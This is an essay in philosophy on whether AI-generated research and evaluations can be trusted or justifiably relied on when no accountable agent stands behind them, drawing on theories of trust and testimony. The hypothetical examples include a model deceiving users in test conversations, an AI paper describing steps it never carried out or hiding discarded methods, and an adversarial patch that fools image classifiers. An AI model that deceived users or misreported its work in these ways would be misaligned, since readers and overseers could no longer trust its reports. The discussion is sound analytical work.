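# Trusting AI-generated research and evaluations when no accountable agent stands behind them

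## Trust, reliance and accountability

Trust in AI-generated research is a topic in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. It has also become a practical problem, because AI systems now write research papers, run and grade tests of other AI systems, and draft arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) starts by observing that reliance on generative AI, which produces text and other content on request, has grown exponentially within a few years and shows little sign of slowing.

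Many philosophers hold that trust, unlike mere reliance, requires someone who can answer for what they do. An AI system does not seem able to do this. Perhaps, then, nobody is justified in believing its work. Or perhaps belief does not require trust, and good evidence that the work is reliable is enough. A person or an institution might answer for the work in the system's place, or the system might turn out to be able to answer for itself. These positions differ partly because people use "trust" to mean different things, so this section begins with those meanings.

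### Betrayal and disappointment

To rely on something is to act or believe on the assumption that it will perform as expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Trust* takes up Richard Holton's point that a person who relies on an event only has to plan on it happening, and can do so while doubting that it will. For example, a walker who crosses an old footbridge because there is no other way over the river relies on it, even if she doubts that the planks will hold.

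Trust seems to be more than reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier asked how the two differ, and most later work starts from her answer. She argued that people whose trust fails have been betrayed, or at least let down, while people who were only relying on someone may just be disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his attitude to them.

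Someone can trust and rely on the same person at the same time. Baier's shopper relies on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard his shelves against poisoners, and she may also trust him to want his customers to be safe. Reliance can also outlast trust. If someone has poisoned the food and the shopper has no other shop to go to, she keeps buying there with suspicion and relies on the poisoner's fear of a new security guard.

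Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust, pointed out that a person may fail by accident, and that feeling betrayed is then out of place. So the definition of trust needs to mention fault. To trust someone is to rely on them and expect them to honour that reliance; if they fail through their own fault, they betray the person who trusted them, whereas a failure of mere reliance only disappoints.

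### What trust adds to reliance

For Baier, the trusting person expects goodwill. She defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Counting on someone's fear or self-interest is not trust, however dependable those motives may be. She also noticed that trust usually leaves the other person some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple may mean well, but he has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to him.

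Few philosophers now accept goodwill as the general answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people trust strangers without presuming goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones at first tried to save the idea by broadening goodwill to include conscientiousness and the like, but she later gave that up because the term would have covered almost any positive motive.

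Her later account replaces it with responsiveness. A trustworthy person is competent, and treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to do what that person is counting on. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a manuscript defending the same account, explains why people would want a concept for this. A river can flood a farm and the farmer can build an embankment, but the river cannot anticipate the farmer. Dogs can anticipate each other, so when one signals that it is about to attack, the other adjusts. Human beings can also take into account that another person's plans depend on what they will do. This is still not trust, since share traders guess at one another's guesses without acting for the sake of those who depend on them. Trust begins when one person counts on another to respond to the dependence itself. The other person must therefore know about the dependence,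 which is a drawback of the account if, as Baier thought, people often trust others who are unaware of it.

For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who always brings too much lunch to work, so that a colleague can rely on eating the leftovers. If the two enjoy eating together, and one describes tomorrow's menu and the other says how much she is looking forward to it, the first has taken on a commitment, and the second can reasonably expect an apology if no lunch arrives. A role can also confer a commitment, so the account is easy to apply to auditors, referees and safety testers.

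Distrust, on the same account, is believing that someone has the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Neither trust nor distrust fits something that has no commitment, such as a shelf, so declining to trust a machine need not mean being suspicious of it. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to the account. After a sinking, a sailor in the water trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers kept that commitment.

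Only agents can have goodwill, responsiveness or commitment, but C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that people can also place in objects. In this sense, trusting something means relying on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but doesn't trust it, because they check it before each step. On firm ground, the same person trusts it and walks along thinking of other things. If that ground gives way, they feel a shock sharper than disappointment. Climbers also speak of trusting their ropes in this way.

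Nguyen does not think a rope is open to moral criticism. He compares the feeling when one fails to the betrayal people feel when their memory or hands fail them, because something they had made part of their own functioning has broken down. He presents this as one form of trust, alongside forms that require an agent. Sanford Goldberg instead explains anger at a failed phone as anger at the people who made it. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope wants to know about that rope and its history of use, whatever the manufacturer intended. He adds that people who build machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work internally, which makes it harder to explain trust in a system as trust in its builders.

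### Thick and thin accounts

Philosophers sort accounts of trust from thin to thick. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* places accounts that equate trust with reliance at the thin end, closely followed by those that equate it with an estimate of how likely the other is to do the job. Accounts at the thick end require a belief in the other's goodwill or integrity. For questions about machines, it is more useful to divide accounts by moral responsibility. Here, a thick account allows trust only in agents who bear moral responsibility, while a thin account treats trust as a kind of reliance and so allows trust in machines.

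Margaret Urban Walker's account is thick in this sense. She argues that trusting people means holding them responsible, which involves expecting both that they will do something and that they should. Nguyen's account is thin, although he requires more than reliance. Paul Faulkner recognizes both kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus the belief that the other person will do what they are relied on to do. Affective trust adds the expectation that they ought to do it and will do it for that reason. On his account, only someone with affective trust can be betrayed.

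A thick account of trust need not limit it to individual people. Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", and she counted firms and government bodies among the things that have a will. Someone who follows her could trust a laboratory but only rely on its software.

Intuitions about cases probably won't settle which account is right. Philosophers have been comparing these intuitions for decades, but as *From Trust to Trustworthiness* observes, they differ and nobody has a theory of which ones to reject. It would be unfortunate if every decision about AI-generated work had to wait until the debate was settled.

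### Relying on the careless tax adviser

Relying on someone may not require trusting them. Pritchard describes a client who knows that his tax adviser is slapdash, but also that the adviser's boss regularly audits the work. The client has good reason to rely on the adviser to get the taxes right, but does not trust him, because the adviser is not trustworthy on this matter.

Whether the client's attitude to the adviser counts as trust is a separate question from whether the client is justified in believing that the tax return is correct. Pritchard holds that the attitude does not count as trust, though it might on a thin account. Either way, the client's justification depends on how often and how thoroughly the boss does the audit, and on whether he knows tax law.

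In *On trusting chatbots*, P. D. Magnus asks how readers should decide whether to believe a chatbot's output. This is the question that matters for AI-generated research. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it should believe its test results, but it doesn't need to settle what to call its attitude to the software that produced them.

Trust can also be justified but mistaken, as when a person has excellent evidence that someone is trustworthy and turns out to be wrong. Someone who trusts a trustworthy person for no reason is right about them, but the trust is still unjustified. Likewise, an AI system's result may be true even though nobody is yet justified in believing it.

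The two questions are partly connected, though. On some theories of testimony, a speaker gives the hearer their word, and the hearer's justification for believing them depends on it. If these theories are right, a source that cannot give its word cannot provide that kind of justification, and a reader would need other grounds for believing it.

### What accountability consists of

The adviser's boss matters because the adviser has to answer to him. Being accountable in this sense means answering for one's reasons, bearing consequences for failure, and correcting errors. If the boss asks why the adviser entered a holiday flat as a business expense, the adviser owes him an explanation. If the explanation is poor, the adviser may lose the client or his job. He also has to correct the error by filing an amended return.

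Someone can explain a mistake, correct it or bear its consequences without doing all three. A firm may compensate a client for a mistake that nobody at the firm can explain, and a trainee may correct every error pointed out to him without being penalized for any of them. Asking only whether anyone is accountable for a piece of AI-generated work is therefore too simple. Someone might be able to correct the work but not explain it, or might bear the consequences of its failure without having understood it.

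Accountability can also support reliance where there is no trust. Suppose a tax adviser takes care only because he fears his boss. Baier would call the client's attitude mere reliance, since fear is compatible with ill will. Walker includes "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the motives a trustworthy person may have. They would disagree about whether the client trusts the adviser, but the client has the same evidence that the tax return is correct either way.

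Close checking seems to drive out trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, then secretly follows the car the whole way and by then no longer trusts the friend. A little monitoring seems compatible with trust, and philosophers have found it hard to say how much is too much. Losing trust may be serious between friends, but a client who only wants a correct tax return loses little, provided that the audit is real. The client has not watched the audit, however, and so relies on the boss.

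### Depending on work one has not checked

Most of what anyone knows involves a chain like this. Much of it comes from testimony, in which a speaker tells someone that something is so and offers their word as a reason to believe it. On the usual view, trusting testimony means being optimistic that the speaker is doing what a speaker should, which is to know what they assert or at least to tell the truth.

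Epistemic dependence is a wider notion. One person depends on another in this sense when their belief is justified only if the other's work is sound. The client's belief about the tax return depends in this way on the adviser's arithmetic and the boss's audit, even if neither of them ever mentions it. The dependence is opaque when the person relying on the work could not check it, as when the client knows no tax law. Researchers depend opaquely on colleagues in other specialities, and John Hardwig argued that science therefore needs trust in people as well as data.

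Suppose an AI system runs 1,000 test conversations with a new model, grades them, and reports that the model deceived its user in 12. No person has read the transcripts.

A manager who uses the report's figure of 12 in a release decision without questioning it trusts the report in Nguyen's sense. On Hawley's account, she can trust only a party that has a commitment, and the laboratory that published the report may have one even if the AI system does not. Neither account helps determine whether 12 is close to the true value.

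That depends on whether the conversations took place as described and gave the model a real opportunity to deceive, whether the count in the report matches the grades, and whether the grades are right. Grading takes some discretion, since someone or something has to decide whether a misleading half-truth is deception.

Even small grading errors can greatly distort an estimated deception rate. Suppose the grading system flags 12 of 1,000 conversations as deceptive. If nearly all the conversations are honest and the system wrongly flags one honest conversation in every 100, about 10 of the flags are false and only about 2 are real. If it instead never flags an honest conversation but catches only one deception in three, there were about 36 deceptions. The same report therefore fits a deception rate of 0.2 per cent and one of 3.6 per cent, and the manager can't tell from the 12 flags alone which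 is closer to the truth.

She could check some of the grades herself if the laboratory kept the transcripts and she can recognise deception when she reads it. The laboratory could also name an employee to answer for the report. He could order a new run and might lose his job if the report was bad. But he cannot explain why these 12 conversations count as deception and the other 988 do not until he has read some transcripts or has other evidence about how well the system grades.

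## The view that science needs people who can answer for their work

The current debate about whether scientists have to trust one another began with John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig thought that a scientist who can't check a colleague's work can still be justified in believing the result, but that part of the justification lies in the colleague's honesty and competence. If so, a team that replaces a member with an AI system may lose part of its justification, even if the system makes fewer mistakes.

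### Why collaborators have to trust each other

Suppose three people survey a seabird colony to find out whether a rare species of gull is declining there. An ecologist sets up cameras on the cliffs, an ornithologist identifies the birds in 40,000 photographs, and a statistician estimates the population from the ornithologist's counts. The ecologist can't follow the statistics, and the statistician can't tell one species of gull from another. All three believe the conclusion of their paper, but none of them has all the evidence for it.

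The philosopher of science Inkeri Koskinen, in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023), says that Hardwig's view allows two descriptions of such a team. Either the team knows that the gulls are declining but no single member does, or each member knows it, with trust in the others replacing part of the justification. In a second paper (1991), Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

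He said starkly that he believes many things for which he has no evidence, because the world is too big and his time too short for him to collect it, a remark Almassi (2007) highlights in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Most philosophers would say that an expert's word is evidence, so the statistician does have evidence about the gulls, namely what the ornithologist told him. But that testimony is worth little unless the ornithologist is competent and honest, so the statistician depends on the ornithologist on either view.

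Researchers need their colleagues to be honest as well as competent. A skilled ornithologist who is tired of the job could invent the labels for the last 10,000 photographs, and his colleagues would probably not notice. They could hire another ornithologist to check, but then they would depend on her. Peer review likewise works only if the referees are honest and thorough. Koskinen cites Sanford Goldberg's observation that researchers depend on a network of people who "police" their communities.

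Torsten Wilholt added a reason unrelated to fraud. Some of the photographs will be blurred, so the ornithologist has to decide whether to count a doubtful bird as the rare species. If he counts too many, the species looks safer than it is and may lose its legal protection, but if he counts too few, the government may close a fishery that was doing no harm. He can't tell from the photographs which mistake is worse. Wilholt argued that researchers make trade-offs like this throughout their work, so collaborators have to trust each other to make them acceptably.

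Scientists don't trust each other blindly. Susann Wagenknecht, who writes on trust in research groups, says they trust each other because they can't avoid it, and many of their practices reduce the need for trust. They train newcomers, criticize each other's drafts, and document their work so that another expert could check it later. Koskinen calls the resulting position the "necessary trust view". It holds that collaborative science is impossible without trust between people who can answer for what they do, and that scientific communities have to keep that trust under control. The view assumes a thick account of trust.

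### Instruments and the people behind them

Scientists also depend on instruments they do not understand. The ecologist does not know how her camera's sensor turns light into a file. She may well trust it in Nguyen's sense, but Koskinen is concerned with whether a responsible scientist is justified in relying on it.

Goldberg's work suggests how such reliance could be justified. He argues that an instrument has no responsibilities but is the product of careful work by people who do. Koskinen illustrates this with a bridge, where people who cross are trusting the engineers and builders, not the bridge. In the same way, the ecologist who relies on her camera depends on its designers. If a green tint in the pictures made the gulls hard to tell apart, somebody at the manufacturer could find out why.

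Ronald Giere made a related point about the Hubble Space Telescope, whose results come from hardware, software and people working together. We can still usually tell which person is doing a job badly and which piece of equipment is faulty, but only the people can be blamed.

On this view, relying on an instrument is another way of relying on other scientists and engineers. Koskinen points out that the view rests on a fact that could have been otherwise. Until recently, whenever a scientist relied on something she could not check, some person understood it and could answer for it.

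### Koskinen's argument

AI tools, she argues, have changed that fact. Her argument has these steps:

1. Scientists depend on work that they could not check themselves, and this dependence is acceptable only if they manage it through trust.
2. Trust of the required kind is possible only towards an agent who can take responsibility.
3. AI tools are not such agents.
4. Many AI tools are opaque in a way that no human being can remedy, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how they work.
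5. Scientists who use these tools therefore depend on something for which neither the tool nor any person can properly answer.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how science with AI produces knowledge. She calls AI highly useful and does not conclude that scientists should stop using it. Someone who accepts her reasoning could condemn the use of AI in science or give up the necessary trust view, but she finds the arguments for that view too strong to disregard. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between agents but does not agree that opacity has the consequence she draws from it.

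The step about opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations. A process is opaque to someone who does not know everything relevant to it. Often that person could learn the rest, as the ecologist could learn how camera sensors work. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone who, by nature, cannot know everything relevant to it. An image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, may carry out a billion multiplications on a single photograph. A person doing one a second without sleep would need nearly 32 years to repeat them, and would still not know why the program labeled the bird a herring gull.

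A blog essay, Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), gives Humphreys's idea a more practical form. It defines a process as opaque if the person who has to decide can't follow its steps in time, so opacity depends partly on the time and resources needed to inspect the process. This definition is easier to apply but too weak for Koskinen's argument, which requires that no expert could come to understand the classifier. If an expert could do so with enough time and resources, scientists could hire her and trust her.

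Koskinen's main example of how strangely an opaque tool can fail is a small round image that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. To people it looks like a jumble of bright colours, but when it was printed and placed in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster. Anyone could print and use the patch, and it worked in different lighting, from different angles, on different types of classifier and regardless of what else was in the picture. The researchers' explanation was that a classifier has to give one label to a picture containing several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous, and the patch was more conspicuous to it than any real object. Koskinen says it is still not entirely clear why the patch works.

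Suppose the gull team now replaces its ornithologist with a classifier. The ecologist will notice if the classifier labels a gull a toaster, but not if it labels young herring gulls in fog as the rare species. The team could have asked the ornithologist how he tells young birds apart in fog, but the classifier's developers may be unable to say which features it uses. They could build a simpler model that imitates its decisions and is easier to understand, but that model might not work the same way.

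The patch is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Brown and colleagues designed it to fool classifiers, and nobody is trying to do that at the sea cliff. Their result makes it likely that classifiers have unforeseen weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often these matter in ordinary use. They also found this weakness by experiment, without first having to understand the network.

The argument's first step faces a further difficulty. Colleagues need to trust each other largely because a colleague could cheat. A camera can't cheat, and if AI tools are not agents, neither can a classifier. So perhaps researchers who depend on a classifier need only good evidence that it works, which is roughly what Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold about simulations. Koskinen objects that their account leaves out trust and responsibility. But this is a flaw only if dependence on tools has to be managed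 through trust, which is the point in dispute.

Wilholt's value judgements give her a better reason. Training a classifier to identify gulls in effect settles how it treats doubtful birds, perhaps without anyone having chosen the result. The team can take back some of this choice by measuring how often the classifier errs in each direction, deciding how confident it must be before a bird counts as rare, and defending that decision to anyone who asks. But the team can't do this for trade-offs that no one has thought to measure. For instance, training may have improved accuracy on adult birds while reducing it on young ones.

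### AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2, a neural network built by DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists rely on it even though its inner workings are opaque. Jakob Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses it as a counterexample to Koskinen's argument. He holds that relying on an opaque system requires reliability, not trust. In his view, it matters whether researchers have shown empirically that the system is reliable in the context at hand, and whether those researchers are trustworthy and tested it adequately.

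DeepMind's AlphaFold2 has passed an unusually good test in a competition called CASP. The organizers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet made public. bioscience.fi's *Structural biology in the era of artificial intelligence* explains that teams have several weeks to send in predictions, which independent scientists compare with the experimental structures using a score called the global distance test. A score of about 90 counts as competitive with experimental methods, and AlphaFold2 reached roughly that level in 2020. DeepMind could not have looked up the answers, and the assessors did not need to know how the network arrived at its predictions.

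This counts against Koskinen's argument. She requires somebody who can take responsibility for how a tool works, whereas CASP's assessors took responsibility for comparing its predictions fairly with experiments. They can explain their comparison and correct it, and they have reputations to lose if they did it badly. A biologist who relies on AlphaFold2 because of that comparison is not relying on it blindly.

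Ortmann's account still depends on trust, however. Most biologists took no part in CASP, so they rely on its assessors and on the laboratories that measured the structures, and many could not check the work of either. Ortmann accounts for this by requiring that the testers be trustworthy. He does not require anyone to understand the inside of the network. He and Koskinen therefore disagree less about whether science needs trust than about what the trusted person has to know. His position on that question seems stronger, at least where a test like CASP exists.

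His reply depends on the words "in the context at hand". AlphaFold2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but experimenters have determined only a few hundred thousand. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that most of the predictions go untested. Researchers use them unchecked for further modelling, for example in drug discovery, and experiments come much later. CASP could include only proteins whose structures somebody had managed to measure. Proteins that nobody has managed to measure may differ from those in ways that affect the predictions. AlphaFold2 gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps, but researchers then need evidence that the scores are also reliable for unusual proteins.

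The gull survey has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the classifier labels 98 per cent of daylight photographs correctly but only 70 per cent of those taken at dusk, and a tenth of the photographs are from dusk. Its overall accuracy is then about 95 per cent. But if the rare gull feeds mainly at dusk, most photographs of it will be taken when the classifier is least accurate, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of the count the team cares about.

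According to Ortmann's subtitle, dependence on AI poses no "novel problems" for social epistemology, but other philosophers are less sure. Eamon Duede argues that belief in the reliability of instruments is justified differently from belief in the reliability of experts, and that belief in the reliability of deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold2, cannot be reduced to either. Song (2026) also doubts that a match with external objects fully explains reliability, and argues that AlphaFold's comes from how the model and its predictions are connected with other scientific products and communities. That is some reassurance if it means that later work will expose bad predictions, but Zakharova points out that this work can come much later.

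AlphaFold2 is also a favourable case because experimenters can measure the shapes of proteins, biologists agree on how to score a prediction, and CASP could withhold the answers. When an AI system investigates whether a gull population is declining and writes up the result, nobody has a known answer to compare it with.

### From classifiers to systems that write papers

Koskinen's examples are a classifier, which returns a label, and a simulation, which returns numbers. A system that writes papers returns text that can include reasons to believe its conclusions. Whether her argument applies to such a system depends on a claim she makes about human minds.

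Human thinking is opaque too, to other people and often to the thinker. John Zerilli and colleagues have argued that people who demand transparency from automated decision-making are asking for more than human decision-makers could supply. Koskinen replies that science differs from the decisions they discuss, where people may accept a judgement without being able to see how someone reached it. In science, the justification for a claim has to be public so that others can scrutinize it, but it does not need to resemble the thinking that led to the claim. A mathematician who found a theorem in a dream would still have to write out a proof for her colleagues to check.

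Koskinen makes this point against the idea that a scientist and an opaque tool could form a single trustworthy agent. When a classifier's output is the claim, she says, there may be no independent justification to publish, only a rough reconstruction of how the classifier worked. But other AI-generated work can meet the same standard. If an AI system writes a proof and mathematicians find that every line follows from earlier ones, the theorem is established, however the system produced the proof. Koskinen also has no objection to using opaque AI to come up with hypotheses that people then justify without it.

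Someone still has to read the proof. If it runs to 300 pages, or if the system has produced 500 others in the same week, it may be public for years before anyone scrutinizes it. People also have to be able to follow it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* (2026) distinguishes AI systems whose inner workings are unintelligible from those whose outputs are, and reports that AI systems have already designed computer chips too complex for human engineers to understand. A proof that people can't understand could be published in full and still give them no reason to believe its conclusion.

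An AI grader can fail the standard with a one-word output. If the system that flagged 12 of 1,000 conversations as deceptive returned only a verdict on each, the report's deception rate would rest on verdicts that nothing in the report supports. The grader would then be in the same position as the gull classifier, and Koskinen's argument would apply to it in full. The laboratory could respond as Ortmann would, by having people grade a sample of the conversations without seeing the system's verdicts and then comparing their grades with the system's.

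It could also have the grader write down its reasons. Koskinen's doubt about models that imitate a classifier seems to apply here too, since the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. By her own standard, though, it does not have to be. If the grader writes that the model claimed to have saved a file when it had not, a reader can check this in the transcript, and it is a good reason to call the conversation deceptive even if something else led to the flag. If the grader writes only that the model's tone was evasive, the reader has little to check, and how the grader reached its verdict matters again. Written reasons also help less with the other 988 conversations, because someone has to read all of a conversation to confirm that it contains no deception.

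Most research papers are easier to check than a bare verdict but harder to check than a proof. Suppose an AI system labels the gull team's photographs, analyses the counts and writes the paper. A statistician who reads it can judge whether the method suits the data and whether the conclusion follows from the figures, but she can't tell from the text whether the system used all 40,000 photographs, or whether it tried eight methods and reported only the one that showed a decline.

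Readers of a paper by human authors also cannot check for themselves that the work was done as described. *In the room but not on the byline*, a 2026 opinion piece on addiction research, observes that reviewers rarely re-run analyses and editors cannot audit the raw data for every submission, so publishing relies on professional norms and accountability. On the necessary trust view, readers of a human paper trust the authors to have done what they say they did. To trust the AI system's paper in the same way, they would need a person who knows what the system did, and there may not be one. Koskinen's argument therefore applies to a paper's account of how the work was done, even where readers can assess the reasoning for themselves.

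Good prose makes the gap easier to overlook. According to the same opinion piece, fluent writing can pass for knowledge, and peer review may then turn into proofreading for style. Unlike the single word "toaster", a methods section looks like a justification even if the system never carried out the steps it describes. If the gull team publishes its photographs and code, an outsider can rerun the analysis and check whether the decline is still there, but this won't reveal the seven methods that the system tried first and left out.

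## The view that AI text gives no one's word and is not a safe source

When the statistician on the gull team writes that he used all 40,000 photographs, he also gives readers his word that he did, and they can complain to him if he didn't. Some philosophers think that a person's word is a special kind of reason for belief, which a text with nobody behind it cannot supply. Pritchard makes a different objection to generative AI, that even its correct answers could easily have been wrong.

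### Giving one's word

In 1946 J. L. Austin compared telling people things with promising. Someone who is given a promise may rely on it, and someone who hears a speaker say "I know" may claim to know at second hand. A speaker who says "I know" carelessly can be responsible for the trouble that follows.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, turns Austin's remark into a theory. Suppose a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. He slights her if he doesn't count this as any reason to believe it, unless he doubts something else, such as a watch he saw her bang against a lamp-post. If he had only overheard her telling someone else, he could have ignored her words without slighting her. Hinchman explains this by arguing that telling someone something is inviting them to trust you. The invitation itself provisionally entitles the man to believe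 that it is noon, without evidence of how often she is right. In return, she becomes accountable to him, so if somebody challenges his belief, he can demand that she give a reason for it.

Richard Moran set out a similar view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), and philosophers now call this family of theories the assurance view. For Moran, a speaker's words become a reason to believe because she openly takes responsibility for their truth. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a guest who sees his host walk to the fridge, obviously for another beer, and so has evidence that there is beer in it. If the host tells him so, the guest also has someone to complain to if the fridge is empty.

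Moran thinks that anyone who overhears a speaker gets the same reason to believe her as the person addressed, because both know that she has exposed herself to complaint. The reviewer compares this to speed limits, which give every driver a reason to expect others to roughly obey them, even though only the police can enforce them. Hinchman limits the entitlement to the person addressed, but he counts a journal's readers among the people an author may be addressing. So on either account, readers of an ordinary research paper have its authors' word.

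If an AI system wrote the paper and nobody vouches for it, its readers are more like the guest watching his host walk to the fridge. They may have good evidence for the paper's claims, but nobody has assured them that the claims are true.

### Text that nobody asserts

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to people publishing text from large language models (LLMs) as though someone had written it. In its words, a sentence from an LLM "is said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The essay argues that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words. If two people published identical texts after thinking in different ways, it would make sense to respond to them differently. Readers want to ask the writer for examples, find out which possibilities she rejected, and see how her view changes. They also want her to stake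 some reputation on what she says, so that they can keep track of who has been right about what.

The essay shows with an example why it matters who said something. David is deciding whether to ostracize Alice, because Carol has called her a liar and Bob has called her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both repeating what Eve told them, David has only one witness. A safety team could likewise mistake two reassuring reports about a new model for independent evidence if the same AI system had written both.

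Unlike many objections to AI text, this one would hold even if LLMs turned out to have minds, because the text would still not be the testimony of the person who published it as their own. The author concedes that the objection weakens as that person rewrites more of the text.

Some of the argument is about what makes a good forum post. The essay argues that people who want to share surprising LLM text don't know enough to publish it if they haven't investigated its claims, and could write something better themselves if they have. But a statistician who has checked 500 estimates from an AI system may have nothing better to offer than the table of estimates. The essay also objects that no mind behind the text is investigating anything, so there will be no experiments or self-correction. This objection fits a chatbot's answer pasted into a post better than it fits a system that runs the experiments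 it reports. A reader can ask such a system to run another experiment, although nobody will have staked a reputation on the new result either.

### The teacher who does not believe her lessons

Jennifer Lackey argues that people can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what she is saying. In Marshall's interview *On Testimony*, she describes a schoolteacher who is a devout creationist. The teacher researches evolutionary theory for her biology lessons and reliably tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she does not believe. Lackey holds that the pupils still come to know it. Philosophers have often pictured testimony as a bucket brigade, in which nobody can pass on water they don't have, and the teacher seems to be a counterexample. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* contrasts Lackey's "statement view" with the dominant "belief view", on which words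 merely express private beliefs.

If Lackey is right, AI text can be worth believing even if no one behind it believes it. But according to *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman's (2008) review of her book of the same name, she does require testimony to be "reliable, safe and sensitive". Roughly, it must usually be true, it could not easily have been false, and the speaker would not have given it if it had been false.

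The hearer also needs some reason to accept a statement. Lackey imagines someone who sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English and reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. The diary is reliable, but for all the finder knows, aliens write diaries as fiction or use the word "not" to affirm things. Lackey thinks it would be irrational for the finder to believe the diary. Someone reading the first paper from a new AI system knows more than the finder does, since people built the system and trained it on human language. But if she has no idea how often the system's results turn out to be correct, she has little more reason than the finder to believe a surprising one.

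Zimmerman accepts that the pupils learn from the teacher but doubts that her mind is irrelevant. Her lessons are reliable because she is committed to keeping her religious beliefs out of the classroom. Most people who say things they don't believe are liars, flatterers or schemers, so listeners have good reason to care what a speaker believes. Someone relying on an AI system needs a different explanation of why its statements match the facts, such as how its developers trained it or what they checked.

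Critics of Lackey's example also point out that the biologists whose work the teacher read did know about human evolution. An AI system that repeats textbook biology is in much the same position as the teacher, but when a system reports 12 deceptive conversations in 1,000, nobody knew that number beforehand. On Lackey's account, readers could still learn the number from the report, but they would need evidence that the system gets new results right, and a high score on textbook questions is weak evidence of that.

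### How much an assurance adds

A careless author can give her word as firmly as a careful one. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, points out that Moran accepts this. For Moran, an assurance gives the hearer a reason, but whether that reason is good depends on whether the speaker is sincere and formed her belief responsibly. Schmitt thinks this undermines the comparison between assuring and promising. A neighbour who thoughtlessly promises to weed the garden is still bound to do it, so the promise is a good reason to hold him to it. But if he thoughtlessly assures someone that it rained in Portland, he has not given them a good reason to believe it.

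*The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If an unreliable speaker's assurance can give a hearer a reason to believe something, trust seems to create reasons out of nothing. If only a reliable speaker's assurance can, the reason seems to come entirely from the speaker's reliability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* outline Moran and Benjamin McMyler's argument for the assurance view. A hearer who believes something on a speaker's word may complain to her if it is false, and they argue that he could not acquire this right if her word were merely evidence. They seem right that the guest has no complaint against a host who walked to an empty fridge without saying anything. But a right to complain makes a claim more likely to be true only if the prospect of complaints makes speakers careful.

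The reviewer of Moran's book thinks Moran must rely on the hearer reasoning roughly that the speaker would not have exposed herself to complaint without a good argument, so there probably is one. If so, her assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence, and other evidence could replace it. For example, a reader who has rerun the gull team's analysis and found the same decline needs the statistician's word less.

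Hinchman would not accept that the hearer has to reason like this. On his view, a reader may believe a human author's paper until something counts against it, but she must find her own grounds for believing an AI system's paper. This gives her more work, but it does not show that she can't find those grounds or that they would be worse than an author's word. She also has nobody to demand reasons from if the AI system's paper misleads her, which may matter a great deal if she has acted on it.

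### Treating AI systems as if they were witnesses

One way to look for those grounds is to assess an AI system much as people assess human experts. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) proposes treating AI systems as if they gave testimony, without claiming that they do. Most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, and Bell presumes that current systems have no intentions.

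Other philosophers have changed the definitions instead. Ori Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for output that states or implies something, is produced without direct human involvement, and strikes people much as human testimony does. Rico Hauswald widened the notion of an epistemic authority to cover AI systems. Bell objects that Hauswald's definition makes tree rings an authority on a tree's age, and that Freiman's may exclude an essay that a student picked from several AI-generated drafts. New definitions also don't help anyone decide which of two AI systems to believe.

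Bell adapts Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. To learn about one thing from another, a researcher needs observable similarities that produce or explain the feature she is interested in, and she must know of no difference that breaks the connection. A layperson choosing between two human experts can look at their track records, signs of bias and whether other experts agree. These help her because they bear on who is likely to be right, so Bell expects them to help with AI systems too.

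Track records are useful for judging AI systems, much as they are for judging human experts. Agreement among models can be weaker evidence than agreement among experts who reached the same conclusion separately, because models trained on much the same text may share a mistake. Bell lists training data among the features of AI systems that have no human counterpart, and under Hesse's last condition a careful user would take this difference into account.

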